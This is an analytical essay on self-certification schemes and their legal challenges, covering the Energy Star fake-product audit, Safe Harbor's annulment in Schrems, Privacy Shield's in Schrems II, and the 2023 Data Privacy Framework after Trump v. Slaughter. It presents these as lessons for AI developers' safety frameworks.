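# Self-certification under legal challenge, and what it shows about AI developers' safety frameworks

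## What self-certification is and how it can fail

Under self-certification, a company declares that it meets a standard, and the declaration takes effect without anyone outside the company checking it first. Governments rely on it in areas such as consumer labels, transfers of personal data abroad, pollution reporting and defence contracts. It now matters for frontier AI developers (the companies that train general-purpose models using the most computing power), because laws from 2025 and 2026, including California's SB 53, require them to write their own safety frameworks, follow them and report on them. Courts and regulators have criticised earlier self-certification arrangements for decades, and their objections are a fair guide to how the new ones may fail.

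### The Energy Star test

Energy Star, an American label for energy-efficient products, is a simple first example of self-certification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 as a voluntary mark for efficient computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined as a partner in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 60 kinds of product and over 40,000 models. A good deal of money depended on it. Federal agencies had to buy products that carried the label or a related federal designation, some buyers could claim tax credits, and the 2009 stimulus law put nearly $300 million into state rebates for labelled appliances. To get the label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, submitted a form with the product's energy figures and certified that they met the specification. Most product categories did not require independent measurements.

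In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, began testing what this process would catch. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) recounts that investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and that Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2, and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

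One of the 15 was "Black Gold", a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The energy figures on the form were plausible, the software checked only for outlying numbers, and EPA officials conceded afterwards that probably no one had read the description. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes, and a room air cleaner was approved in 11 days although its photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. An official did become suspicious of the dehumidifier, because its figures were 20 per cent better than those of the best comparable product on the list. The official asked the firm whether the figures were right, the firm replied by e-mail that they were, and the dehumidifier was approved.

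The four products whose categories required independent verification are more useful than the clock to anyone designing a scheme, because they show that requiring an outside check helped only if an official confirmed it with the outside body. GAO claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, a designated testing body, had tested its ventilating fan. Officials contacted the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing organisation, but GAO left the box blank and officials accepted an e-mailed assurance instead. GAO received no answer about the fourth product, a string of lights.

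GAO's invented products carried invented figures that met the specification, so their approval shows that a determined liar could get the label, but not how many real manufacturers lied. GAO also did not examine the checks made after a product went on sale, which were the basis of the two agencies' defence. In a March 2010 statement, reprinted in The Electricity Forum's *EPA, DOE take steps to strengthen ENERGY STAR*, the agencies reported that EPA had tested 20 television models and 16 imaging products in 2009 and found every one compliant. They added that manufacturers often test their competitors' products.

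Thirty-six models is a small sample of 40,000. The evidence for earlier years is even more limited. According to agency records in GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), EPA tested no Energy Star products from 1992 through 2001, and 244 models between 2002 and 2009. It seems unlikely that anyone, including EPA, could have known how many labels were false.

Officials also thought the criminal law on false statements had some deterrent value. The forms cited the wrong title of the US Code for it, and the partnership agreements did not cite it.

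### How the programme changed

EPA and the Department of Energy had begun reforms before GAO published its report. They agreed in September 2009 to bring in laboratory testing, and EPA (2010) announced an expansion of testing on 19 March 2010, a week before the report came out. Temporary rules followed within days, set out in EPA's *Resuming Product Qualifications*. Manufacturers could no longer label a product until EPA had approved a laboratory report, and new partners no longer received the logo simply for joining.

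The lasting change took effect on 1 January 2011. EPA's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* compares the old and new systems. Until 2010, the manufacturer tested the product, confirmed that it conformed and applied the label, while EPA reviewed the submitted data and verified a few models. From 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory had to run the tests, and an independent certification body had to review the results before the product could carry the label. Manufacturers could still run tests in their own unaccredited laboratories under a witnessed or supervised arrangement, according to *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer.

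Certification bodies also retest products already on sale. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* currently requires the certifier to choose the models, taking up to half from EPA's nominations and the rest at random, and to report any failure to EPA within two business days. EPA (2024) counted 1,218 models tested and 74 disqualified in 2023, about five times as many tests as EPA had managed in the eight years to 2009. The failure rate for the whole market can't be calculated from these figures, because EPA nominates some of the models and some of the 74 may have failed in an earlier year's round.

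Manufacturers pay for this, and some told GAO in 2011 that they were thinking of cutting back their participation because of the cost. Others complained that they needed the label to sell in many markets, so the voluntary programme had begun to work like regulation, yet it gave them no independent review when EPA disqualified a product. EPA had no statutory power to enforce the programme's rules and relied on trademark law and the partnership agreements. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR*, the programme is now moving to the Department of Energy, with the transfer due to finish by July 2027.

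### Self-certification and its neighbours

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses "attestation" for any issued statement that a product or process has met its requirements. An attestation is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer issues it, and a certification if it comes from an organisation independent of both manufacturer and user.

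In regulation, "attestation" usually has the narrower meaning of a formal statement by a company, or by a named officer, that something about the company's conduct or product is true. Self-certification requires an attestation and a rule that gives it immediate effect, so that the company may use the label, receive the data or bid for the contract. Attestation can also occur without self-certification, as when a company already certified by an outsider must still sign a statement every year.

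Under third-party certification, a body separate from the company and the regulator checks compliance, but its income often comes from the companies it assesses. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, observes in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) that regulated companies generally choose and pay their assessors. Under government approval, officials examine the evidence themselves and decide whether to approve the product before it reaches the market. Under a voluntary code, a company makes a public promise, but no authority accepts that promise in place of a check, and making it gives the company no legal permission.

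Real schemes don't fit neatly into these categories. Joining Energy Star was voluntary, and before 2011 EPA "approved" products for its lists. It was still self-certification in substance, because EPA relied on figures that no one outside the manufacturer had seen produced.

### Why governments choose it

The first reason for self-certification is cost. ACUS describes agencies that must oversee a growing number of companies and products without a matching growth in resources. It offers this as a reason to bring in third parties, but accepts that requiring companies to assess themselves and report may sometimes be enough. In 2009, EPA's budget for the whole Energy Star programme was $49.7 million, or roughly $1,200 for each labelled model, and that money also had to cover the programme's work on buildings and industry.

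Speed also matters, especially for products that quickly become outdated. The programme revises its specifications for office equipment about every two years, so a six-month approval would use up a quarter of the time that a specification is current. Honest manufacturers benefited from the same one-day approvals that embarrassed the agencies in GAO's test.

Another argument for self-certification is that the company knows its product best. It designed the product, employs the engineers and holds the test results, and an inspector would probably have to start by asking for them. This argument is strongest when the technology is new and few outsiders understand it, but that is also when outsiders are least able to tell a careful declaration from a careless one.

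The law article *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* argues that US federal agencies have used the technique successfully, even though it seems contradictory to hand a task back to the companies whose conduct made regulation necessary. Michael, a law professor who reviewed American programmes of self-enforcement and self-reporting in workplace safety, pollution, food and transport, found that some worked better than others and traced the difference to their design.

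Carnahan and Phelps list three circumstances in which regulators generally accept self-certification: the consequences of failure are low, there are suitable penalties for selling non-conforming products, or there are suitable means of taking such products off the market. They join the three with "and/or", which leaves open whether strong penalties can stand in for low stakes. If they can, self-certification is defensible even for dangerous activities, but because penalties come after the harm, it may be suitable only where the stakes are low. Official advice leans towards the more restrictive view. A review of regulation by the Clinton White House (1994) held that where non-compliance is very risky, as in nuclear power, direct government control may be the only feasible approach, and ACUS asks for more rigour and more independence in outside assessment as the risk rises.

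### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Self-certification schemes differ so much that a general verdict on them is not worth much. Five questions bring out the differences that matter.

1. **Who writes the standard?** For Energy Star the government did, and manufacturers only declared that they met it. A company that also writes the standard can keep its promise by promising little.
2. **Who measures compliance?** Whoever measures has some say over the sample, the settings and the method. GAO cites findings by the Department of Energy's inspector general and the magazine *Consumer Reports* that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate the results of energy tests.
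3. **Who checks the measurement?** A company's own laboratory can produce sound figures if someone else watches the test or repeats it later. It matters who pays the checker, and whether anyone contacts the checker at all.
4. **What does a false declaration cost?** The penalty in the statute book is only part of the answer, since a company will also weigh the chance of being caught. Before 2011 an Energy Star manufacturer stood to lose the label, and in principle faced prosecution, but EPA tested very few models.
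5. **Whom does the promise bind?** Usually only the company that makes it. For a refrigerator this hardly matters, because its consumption depends on how the manufacturer built it. It matters a great deal when the danger comes from someone who promised nothing, such as a government that can demand the personal data a company has undertaken to protect.

### Two kinds of challenge and three outcomes

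Legal challenges to self-certification take two forms. In a challenge to the scheme, the claimant argues that the authority had no right to accept companies' declarations, or accepted them on inadequate terms. In a challenge to a participant, the claimant accuses one company of breaking its promise or making a false declaration, without disputing the scheme itself.

Energy Star produced disputes of the second sort. In January 2010 the appliance maker Haier America settled a Department of Energy investigation into four freezer models that may have used more power than the company had reported, and agreed to repair them for free. After competitors complained about how LG Electronics tested certain refrigerators, the department ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some of them, and the two sides went to federal court over the proper test method. Such cases still arise under the separate,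 compulsory rules for appliances. *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports a suit by the department to collect a civil penalty for breaches of federal certification and efficiency requirements.

Legal challenges to a participant and to the scheme itself are evidence of different things. A successful case against a participant shows that a declaration was false or a promise broken. It also shows that someone was checking and that the breach had consequences, which may be the best argument for keeping the scheme. A successful case against the scheme takes away the permission of every company that relied on it, including those that kept their word. GAO's investigation was an audit with no legal force, so it fits neither category. GAO criticised the programme's design without accusing any real manufacturer.

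People who say a self-certification regime has "collapsed" may mean any of three things. A court may annul it, as the European Union's highest court did in 2015 with the Safe Harbor scheme for data transfers. A regulator or legislature may replace it with another method. The Energy Star label still exists, for example, but since 2011 manufacturers have needed more than their own declaration to earn it. Or the authorities may keep self-certification and add safeguards, such as spot tests, heavier penalties or a signed statement from a senior officer. In that case, the company's declaration still takes effect before anyone else has examined it.

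## Safe Harbor: the data-transfer scheme annulled in 2015

Safe Harbor was an arrangement between the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the US Department of Commerce. From 2000 to 2015 it let American companies receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Many companies broke the rules, but the court that annulled the scheme gave other reasons for its decision.

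### EU law on exporting data

Directive 95/46, the EU's 1995 data protection law, prohibited companies from sending personal data to a country outside the EU unless that country ensured "an adequate level of protection". The European Commission could issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protected personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Without one, a company needed another legal basis, such as the consent of the person concerned or a contract with suitable safeguards.

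The United States had no general privacy law to support such a finding, so the two sides negotiated a substitute. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2000) accepted that protection was adequate if the American company receiving the data had signed up to seven principles, which the Commerce Department had drafted in consultation with industry and the public. Companies had to tell people why they collected data, offer a choice about passing it to others, put conditions on those transfers, keep the data secure and accurate, let people see and correct it, and provide a way to resolve complaints.

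### How a company joined

A company first published a privacy policy committing itself to the principles. One of its officers then signed a letter to the US Department of Commerce that described the policy and identified the government body with power over the company and the independent body that would hear complaints. The company received the scheme's benefits from the date it self-certified, and it had to renew the certification every year. Companies also had to verify their own compliance, but the department's guidance let them choose between a self-assessment and an outside assessor.

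The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce Safe Harbor through its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Joining was voluntary, but a company that publicly promised to follow the principles and then ignored them was deceiving consumers. According to the US Department of Commerce's *How does an organization self-certify that it adheres to the Safe Harbor*, false statements to the department might also break the federal law on false statements.

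Relying on the FTC's deception power left gaps. Banks and telephone companies couldn't join, because the FTC had no authority over them. Members were required to publish a privacy policy, but a company that didn't publish one had arguably made no promise that the FTC could enforce.

In 1999, before the scheme began, the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities (the Article 29 Working Party) warned that any American organisation claiming membership could receive European data until someone complained and an authority investigated.

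### How many companies complied

Problems with Safe Harbor appeared early. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* describes a 2001 study that found few members, low compliance among them, and no evidence of significant supervision by the Commerce Department. The Commission examined a tenth of the members in 2004 and found that fewer than half had posted policies covering all seven principles.

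The most detailed count is in *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), a study for Galexia, an Australian privacy consultancy. Connolly checked every entry on the public list, at a time when the Commerce Department claimed nearly 1,700 certified organisations. He downloaded 1,597 entries on 17 October 2008 and had 1,109 left after removing duplicates, irrelevant entries and lapsed members. He tested these against only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and complaints, and did some basic website checks.

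| Reason for removing a company | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Current members at the start | | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy unreachable | 57 | 1,052 |
| Policy did not mention Safe Harbor | 127 | 925 |
| Policy gave no proper information on the complaints body | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Named a complaints body or privacy programme that had closed or did not list the company | 34 | 505 |
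| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Misleading seals or claims of official certification | 6 | 348 |

The final figure of 348 is strict in two respects. Connolly removed 151 companies for not putting their policies on an open website. The Commerce Department did not insist on this until 2013, although the Commission thought the 2000 decision had always required public disclosure. He removed another 107 because their chosen arbitrators charged hundreds of dollars an hour. Counting both groups, at most 606 of the 1,109 companies pass, or about 55 per cent. But the tests were also very easy. Anyone with a web browser could have run them, and they could not show what a company did with the data after receiving it.

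Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of those claims were over a year old, and 36 of the organisations also had a private seal programme vouching for their membership. In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, his notes for a European Parliament inquiry, Connolly (2013) raised the count to 427 and said that one in seven public claims of membership was a lie.

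That ratio looks a little high. The Commerce Department listed 3,246 current members in September 2013, and if all of them advertised their membership, 427 false claims would be about one in nine of all membership claims. The same calculation for 2008 gives roughly one in six, so the number of false claims doubled while their share fell. Connolly acknowledged other improvements, including that more than 90 per cent of members now had a public privacy policy, though over 30 per cent still gave no details of their complaints body.

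The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) reports that the Commerce Department had begun reading applications more carefully. It asked for improvements to 56 per cent of first-time applications in 2013, up from 18 per cent in 2010, and 12 per cent of first-time applicants never reached the list. But the department checked only documents and did not evaluate what companies did in practice. As far as the Commission could tell, the department had never removed a company because of a problem uncovered by its own checks. Of the 323 companies it had taken off the list by December 2011, 277 had closed, merged or left at their parent company's request.

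Everything else depended on complaints, and almost none came. The FTC had promised in 2000 to give priority to cases referred by European authorities, but it received none in the first ten years. Those authorities could also suspend transfers to a particular company, but the European Commission knew of no case in which one had. The private complaints bodies had never referred a company to the FTC. One of them received 881 requests in 2010 and upheld three. According to the Commerce Department, most requests to such bodies were about problems like a forgotten password.

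The small number of complaints is weak evidence that companies behaved well, because people in Europe could rarely see what an American company did with their data. *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (2013), a companion paper from the European Commission, states that a majority of companies applied the principles and some did not. It gives no figure, and without inspections of companies' practices the Commission probably could not have given a reliable one.

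The Commission made 13 recommendations, including one that US authorities investigate a certain percentage of companies after certification without waiting for a complaint. EDRi, a European digital rights group, objected that none of the recommendations on enforcement mentioned taking self-certification away from a company that broke the rules.

### The FTC's cases and TRUSTe

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. Ramirez (2016), the agency's chairwoman, counted 39 cases in a letter to the European Commission. Of these, 36 were about false claims of certification, and only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, were about breaches of the privacy principles.

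Many of the 36 cases involved companies that had joined and then failed to renew. In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve such companies at once, including three American football teams, a DNA-testing laboratory and one of the world's largest internet providers. It noted that a lapsed certificate did not necessarily mean the company had broken the scheme's principles. Connolly and Galexia had filed complaints about all twelve the year before. A consultant reading websites had done much of the detection work that the scheme left to European regulators and private complaints bodies.

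The settlements barred the twelve from misrepresenting their membership again, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each later violation, but the FTC announced no fine for the original false claims. Google, Facebook and Myspace had to accept 20-year orders requiring privacy programmes and independent assessments. Companies faced large penalties only if they broke such an order. Google, for example, paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle allegations that it had violated its own. Ramirez points out that the FTC conducts many more investigations than it makes public, so 39 cases understate its work. Even so, only three public cases concerned the substance of the principles, which is very few for a scheme with thousands of members.

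Some companies paid for outside help. TRUSTe sold privacy seals, including one for Safe Harbor, and handled complaints. In November 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every seal-holder annually but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said this was less than 10 per cent of its reviews. The count covers all of TRUSTe's seals, so it does not show how many Safe Harbor members went unreviewed.

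TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015). Consumer groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC answered that it reflected a significant portion of the fees TRUSTe had collected for the reviews it did not carry out, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. A penalty of that size takes back some or all of the gain from a violation but adds little to offset the chance of not being caught. TRUSTe earned its income from the companies it reviewed, a conflict of interest that also arises with organic labels.

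### The Schrems judgment

The case that ended Safe Harbor began with a different complaint, about US surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed large surveillance programmes. Under one of them, PRISM, the NSA obtained data held by American internet companies, all of which appeared to be Safe Harbor members.

Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013 to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate because he saw no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's data and thought the European Commission's adequacy decision had already settled the question. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

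*Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* challenged the Safe Harbor scheme rather than a participant in it. The advocate general's advisory opinion in the case (Bot, 2015) records the High Court's remark that nobody had raised an issue about Facebook's own conduct. The real objection was to the European Commission's finding that American law and practice gave adequate protection.

*Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 6 October 2015, first addresses the powers of national regulators (paragraphs 51 to 66). Only the Court of Justice can annul an adequacy decision, and the decision binds regulators until it does. But a regulator must still investigate a complaint that the decision is wrong, and national law must let the regulator bring well-founded objections before a court.

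The judges then defined "adequate" (paragraphs 73 to 78). The foreign country's law or international commitments must give protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and that protection must work in practice. The Commission must check periodically that its finding of adequacy is still justified. The court said it would review such findings strictly because so many people's fundamental rights were at stake.

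Paragraph 81 contains the court's only general ruling on self-certification. The court held that a country's use of the method is "not in itself contrary" to the requirement of adequate protection, but that its reliability depends on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" through which breaches can be "identified and punished in practice". Unused legal powers would therefore not be enough. The test is hard to apply because the court did not say how many inspections a scheme needs or how large the penalties must be.

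The court did not go on to apply it. It never asked how many breaches the FTC had found, or whether its orders deterred anyone. From paragraph 82 it turned from the companies to the US government:

- The principles applied only to companies that had certified themselves. American public authorities did not have to follow them (paragraph 82).
- The Commission had not made sufficient findings about how the United States ensured protection through its own law or international commitments (paragraph 83).
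- National security, public interest and law enforcement requirements overrode the principles. A company caught between the two had to disregard its privacy promise "without limitation" (paragraphs 84 to 86).
- This allowed interference with the rights of people in Europe, yet the 2000 decision contained no finding that American rules limited such interference (paragraphs 87 and 88).
- Nor did the decision identify an effective remedy. The FTC and the private complaints bodies dealt with companies' behaviour and could not hear a dispute about state surveillance (paragraph 89).

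The court found support for this analysis in the Commission's own 2013 papers. The Commission had described access to data beyond what was strictly necessary and had noted that individuals had no way to seek redress (paragraph 90). The court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy (paragraph 94).

The court annulled the decision on a narrower ground. The Commission had to find that the United States "ensures" adequate protection, but it did not say so in its 2000 decision. Article 1, which contained the adequacy finding, was therefore invalid "without there being any need to examine the content of the safe harbour principles" (paragraphs 97 and 98). The court also struck down Article 3, because the Commission had no authority to restrict national regulators' powers as that article did. The rest of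 the decision depended on those two articles, so the whole decision was invalid.

### What the court did not decide

The court did not rule that self-certification is unlawful or that Safe Harbor had failed the test in paragraph 81. It recorded the Commission's finding that a significant number of companies did not fully follow the principles. But the Commission findings it relied on in paragraph 90 were about surveillance and remedies.

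The judgment also did not declare American law inadequate. Its formal ground was that the Commission had approved transfers without making the finding that EU law required. The passage on general access to communications states a principle of EU law and names no American statute, although most readers must have seen the implication for American law.

In *Safe Harbour*, a commentary published on the day of the ruling, law professor Woods (2015) observes that the court "steered clear" of deciding whether the self-certification system could ever be fit for purpose. Woods is right about that, but the court did decide, in paragraph 81, whether a country may use self-certification at all.

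### Two explanations for the end of Safe Harbor

One explanation is that self-certification failed. A good deal of evidence supports this as a description of how the scheme operated. Government checks rarely went beyond documents, false claims lasted for years, and a first offence brought little penalty. In 2010 German regulators told exporters to check for themselves whether an American recipient's certification was still valid, which suggests that the regulators had little trust in the list. The Commission concluded in 2013 that the scheme could not continue as it was being run. If the court had applied paragraph 81, Safe Harbor would probably have done badly, although most of the hard figures concern paperwork and some had been improving.

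The other explanation is that American surveillance law failed. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a Washington think tank, had defended Safe Harbor by arguing that its purpose was never to restrict data collection for national security, so re-examining it for that reason would be "misfocused". The court agreed that the principles did not restrict the government, but it treated this as a gap in the protection that the Commission should have examined before allowing the transfers.

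The second explanation fits the judgment better. The reasoning in paragraphs 82 to 98 would have been the same if every member had followed the principles perfectly. Independent audits of every company would not have changed it either, because an auditor's certificate, like a company's promise, does not bind the NSA. But if American law had limited surveillance and given Europeans a remedy, the Commission could have made the missing finding. It would still have had to restore the regulators' powers, and a future claimant could then have challenged the weak supervision of companies under paragraph 81.

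The ruling removed the legal basis for every member's transfers under the scheme. Retail Consumer Products Law (2015), a legal blog, had reported over 4,300 certified companies in August 2015, though the total may include lapsed members. Companies could still transfer data by other routes, such as contracts with approved safeguards. The Commission and the Commerce Department had been discussing reforms since the end of 2013. Within a year of the judgment, they replaced the scheme with Privacy Shield, which also relied on self-certification.

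## Privacy Shield and its successor

The European Commission approved Privacy Shield, the replacement for Safe Harbor, on 12 July 2016. American companies still joined by certifying themselves to the US Department of Commerce, and the FTC still enforced their promises. Four years later the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, again because of American surveillance. Its successor, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, has survived one legal challenge, but a US Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 has cast doubt on the independence of the FTC, which also enforces the new framework.

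### What Privacy Shield added

Most of the changes concerned companies. The Commerce Department promised to check that a company's application was complete before listing it, to review members' compliance on its own initiative, and to look for false claims of membership. People who had tried the other complaint routes without success could take a company to binding arbitration. The Commission and the American authorities would review the scheme together every year, whereas the Commission had reviewed Safe Harbor only occasionally.

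*The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes Privacy Shield as an attempt to fix the weaknesses in Safe Harbor with more detailed rules for companies, stronger enforcement and a new Ombudsperson. The US government created the Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. It was the only one of these changes that addressed the objection that Europeans had no remedy when an American agency obtained their data.

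### The Schrems II judgment

After Safe Harbor ended, Max Schrems again asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The dispute was now mainly about standard contractual clauses, model terms that the Commission has approved for data exports. But the Irish High Court also doubted that American law gave adequate protection, despite the Commission's finding in the Privacy Shield decision, and in May 2018 it referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), usually known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice therefore had to consider both the clauses and the Privacy Shield decision.

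By then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had replaced the 1995 directive, but the test was still whether American protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. This time the Commission had stated expressly that the United States ensured adequate protection, and had examined the limits on surveillance at length (paragraphs 163 to 167). The judges could not annul the decision for lacking a finding, as they had in 2015, so they had to consider whether the finding was right.

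They began with the scope of surveillance (paragraphs 178 to 185). EU law allows a government to interfere with privacy only as far as is strictly necessary, and the law that permits the interference must itself set clear limits. The court examined two American legal bases:

- Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covered the PRISM programme. A special US court approved whole programmes once a year, but did not consider whether the agencies had properly targeted particular people. The section set no limits on the power and gave no guarantees to foreigners.
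- Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that allowed the agencies to collect data on its way to the United States. A later presidential directive permitted some of this collection in bulk, and no judge reviewed the access.

Neither met the standard of strict necessity.

The judges also found that Europeans had no rights they could enforce. The presidential directive bound the intelligence agencies, but the US government conceded when the court asked that nobody could sue under it (paragraph 181). The executive order gave no enforceable rights either (paragraph 182).

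This left the Ombudsperson as the only possible remedy, and the court rejected it for two reasons. First, the Ombudsperson was appointed by the Secretary of State, reported to the Secretary and belonged to the State Department, and nothing in the Commission's decision protected the Ombudsperson from dismissal (paragraph 195). Second, nothing in the decision showed that the Ombudsperson could issue orders binding on the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found, but this was a political commitment that individuals could not rely on (paragraph 196).

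The court annulled the whole decision and allowed no transition period.

Company self-certification was again not the reason for the annulment. In its examination of Privacy Shield, in paragraphs 163 to 202, the court mentions self-certified companies only as data recipients whose privacy promises were overridden by American security law. It made no finding there that companies had broken the principles or that the Commerce Department had checked them too little. The additional checks on companies may have improved compliance, but they could not have prevented the annulment.

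The same judgment upheld the Commission's decision on standard contractual clauses, although neither a contract nor a self-certification binds the American government. This is probably because transfers under contracts can be assessed individually, whereas an adequacy decision approves transfers to every certified company at once. If the recipient cannot honour the clauses and nothing else can protect the data, the regulator must stop the transfer.

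### The 2023 framework and its review court

The next agreement changed little for companies, which still certify themselves and accept supervision by the Commerce Department and the FTC. According to Nash, the differences are on the government side. President Biden's Executive Order 14086, signed on 7 October 2022, limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate and provides for a Data Protection Review Court. The Commission adopted its third adequacy decision for the United States on 10 July 2023, against the non-binding advice of the European Parliament.

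The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, first decides a European complaint about surveillance, and the review court can then reconsider and change that decision. The court sits within the US Department of Justice. The attorney general appoints its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog on surveillance, and may dismiss them only for a valid reason. Unlike the Ombudsperson's findings, the court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

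These measures directly address paragraphs 195 and 196 of Schrems II, but the executive branch, not Congress, created them. A president can revoke the order on which the review court depends.

### Why the General Court upheld it

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He sued in a personal capacity, as a user of online platforms that sent his data to the United States. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

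According to a summary published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, Latombe argued that the review court depended on the executive. The judges answered that the oversight board consulted on appointments was independent even though it belonged to the executive branch, that the attorney general needed a valid ground to dismiss a review court judge, and that the executive order prohibited the attorney general and the agencies from improperly influencing the review court's work. Latombe also objected that no Act of Congress had established the review court. The judges held that safeguards could be essentially equivalent without taking the same legal form, so they looked at how well the American rules protected independence rather than at who had issued them.

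Latombe wanted a judge or independent authority to approve bulk collection in advance. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring at least judicial review afterwards, which the new court could provide. It noted that the executive order allowed bulk collection only for a specific, approved intelligence priority that targeted collection could not reasonably meet. It also rejected an argument about automated decisions by companies. Nash explains that the judges found the GDPR or American laws on subjects such as credit and housing would cover most of these decisions.

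Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, finds the General Court's ruling less demanding than the two Schrems judgments. She argues that it relied mainly on the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more latitude over intelligence work, and put aside stricter rulings by the Court of Justice. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, report a more practical objection from data protection groups, who say President Trump could revoke Biden's order instantly and would not hesitate to dismiss members of a judicial body.

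The General Court did not consider events after 2023. Nash attributes this to the type of case, since an action for annulment tests whether a decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it. Early in his second term, Trump had dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, and in November 2025 it still had too few members for a quorum. The judges therefore upheld the framework partly because of a board that was no longer working normally when they ruled. But they noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if that law changes.

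### The four grounds of appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) gives four grounds:

1. **Appointment and dismissal.** The General Court misjudged the evidence and the law, and gave too few reasons, when it held that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not undermine its independence.
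2. **Established by law.** The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a tribunal "previously established by law". Latombe argues that the General Court was wrong to treat the safeguards in the American rules as sufficient, whatever the formal status of those rules.
3. **Bulk collection.** The General Court misread Schrems II when it held that review afterwards was enough. It was also wrong to treat two groups of Court of Justice rulings on data retention as irrelevant, and wrong about what follows from *Big Brother Watch*, a human rights judgment on British surveillance.
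4. **Secret changes.** Biden's order lets the president secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection. Latombe argues that the General Court contradicted itself in accepting this power, and that it misapplied a human rights judgment against Russia.

All four concern government surveillance and the remedy for it, not self-certification by companies or the FTC's supervision of them. The third and fourth depend largely on how the Court of Justice reads its own earlier rulings and those of the human rights court. The second could have the widest effect. If it succeeded, a review body created by executive order might never be good enough, and the United States would probably need an Act of Congress.

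### Trump v. Slaughter and the FTC

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. A 1914 law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two commissioners their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

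The US Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to remove the officials who exercise it. The majority regarded the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as plainly executive. The ruling struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

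The effect on other bodies is less clear. The majority declined to decide whether Congress may protect judges in specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the ruling did not settle whether a president can directly remove officials whom a department head appointed. That question could matter for the Data Protection Review Court, because the attorney general appoints its judges.

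### noyb's case against the framework

On the day of the ruling, the privacy group noyb, which Schrems chairs, declared in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the framework's entire structure had "just collapsed". The group was more careful in the letter it sent to the Commission the next day, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). It accepted that the adequacy decision stays in force until the Commission repeals it or a court annuls it, and asked for an orderly repeal that gives companies time to adjust.

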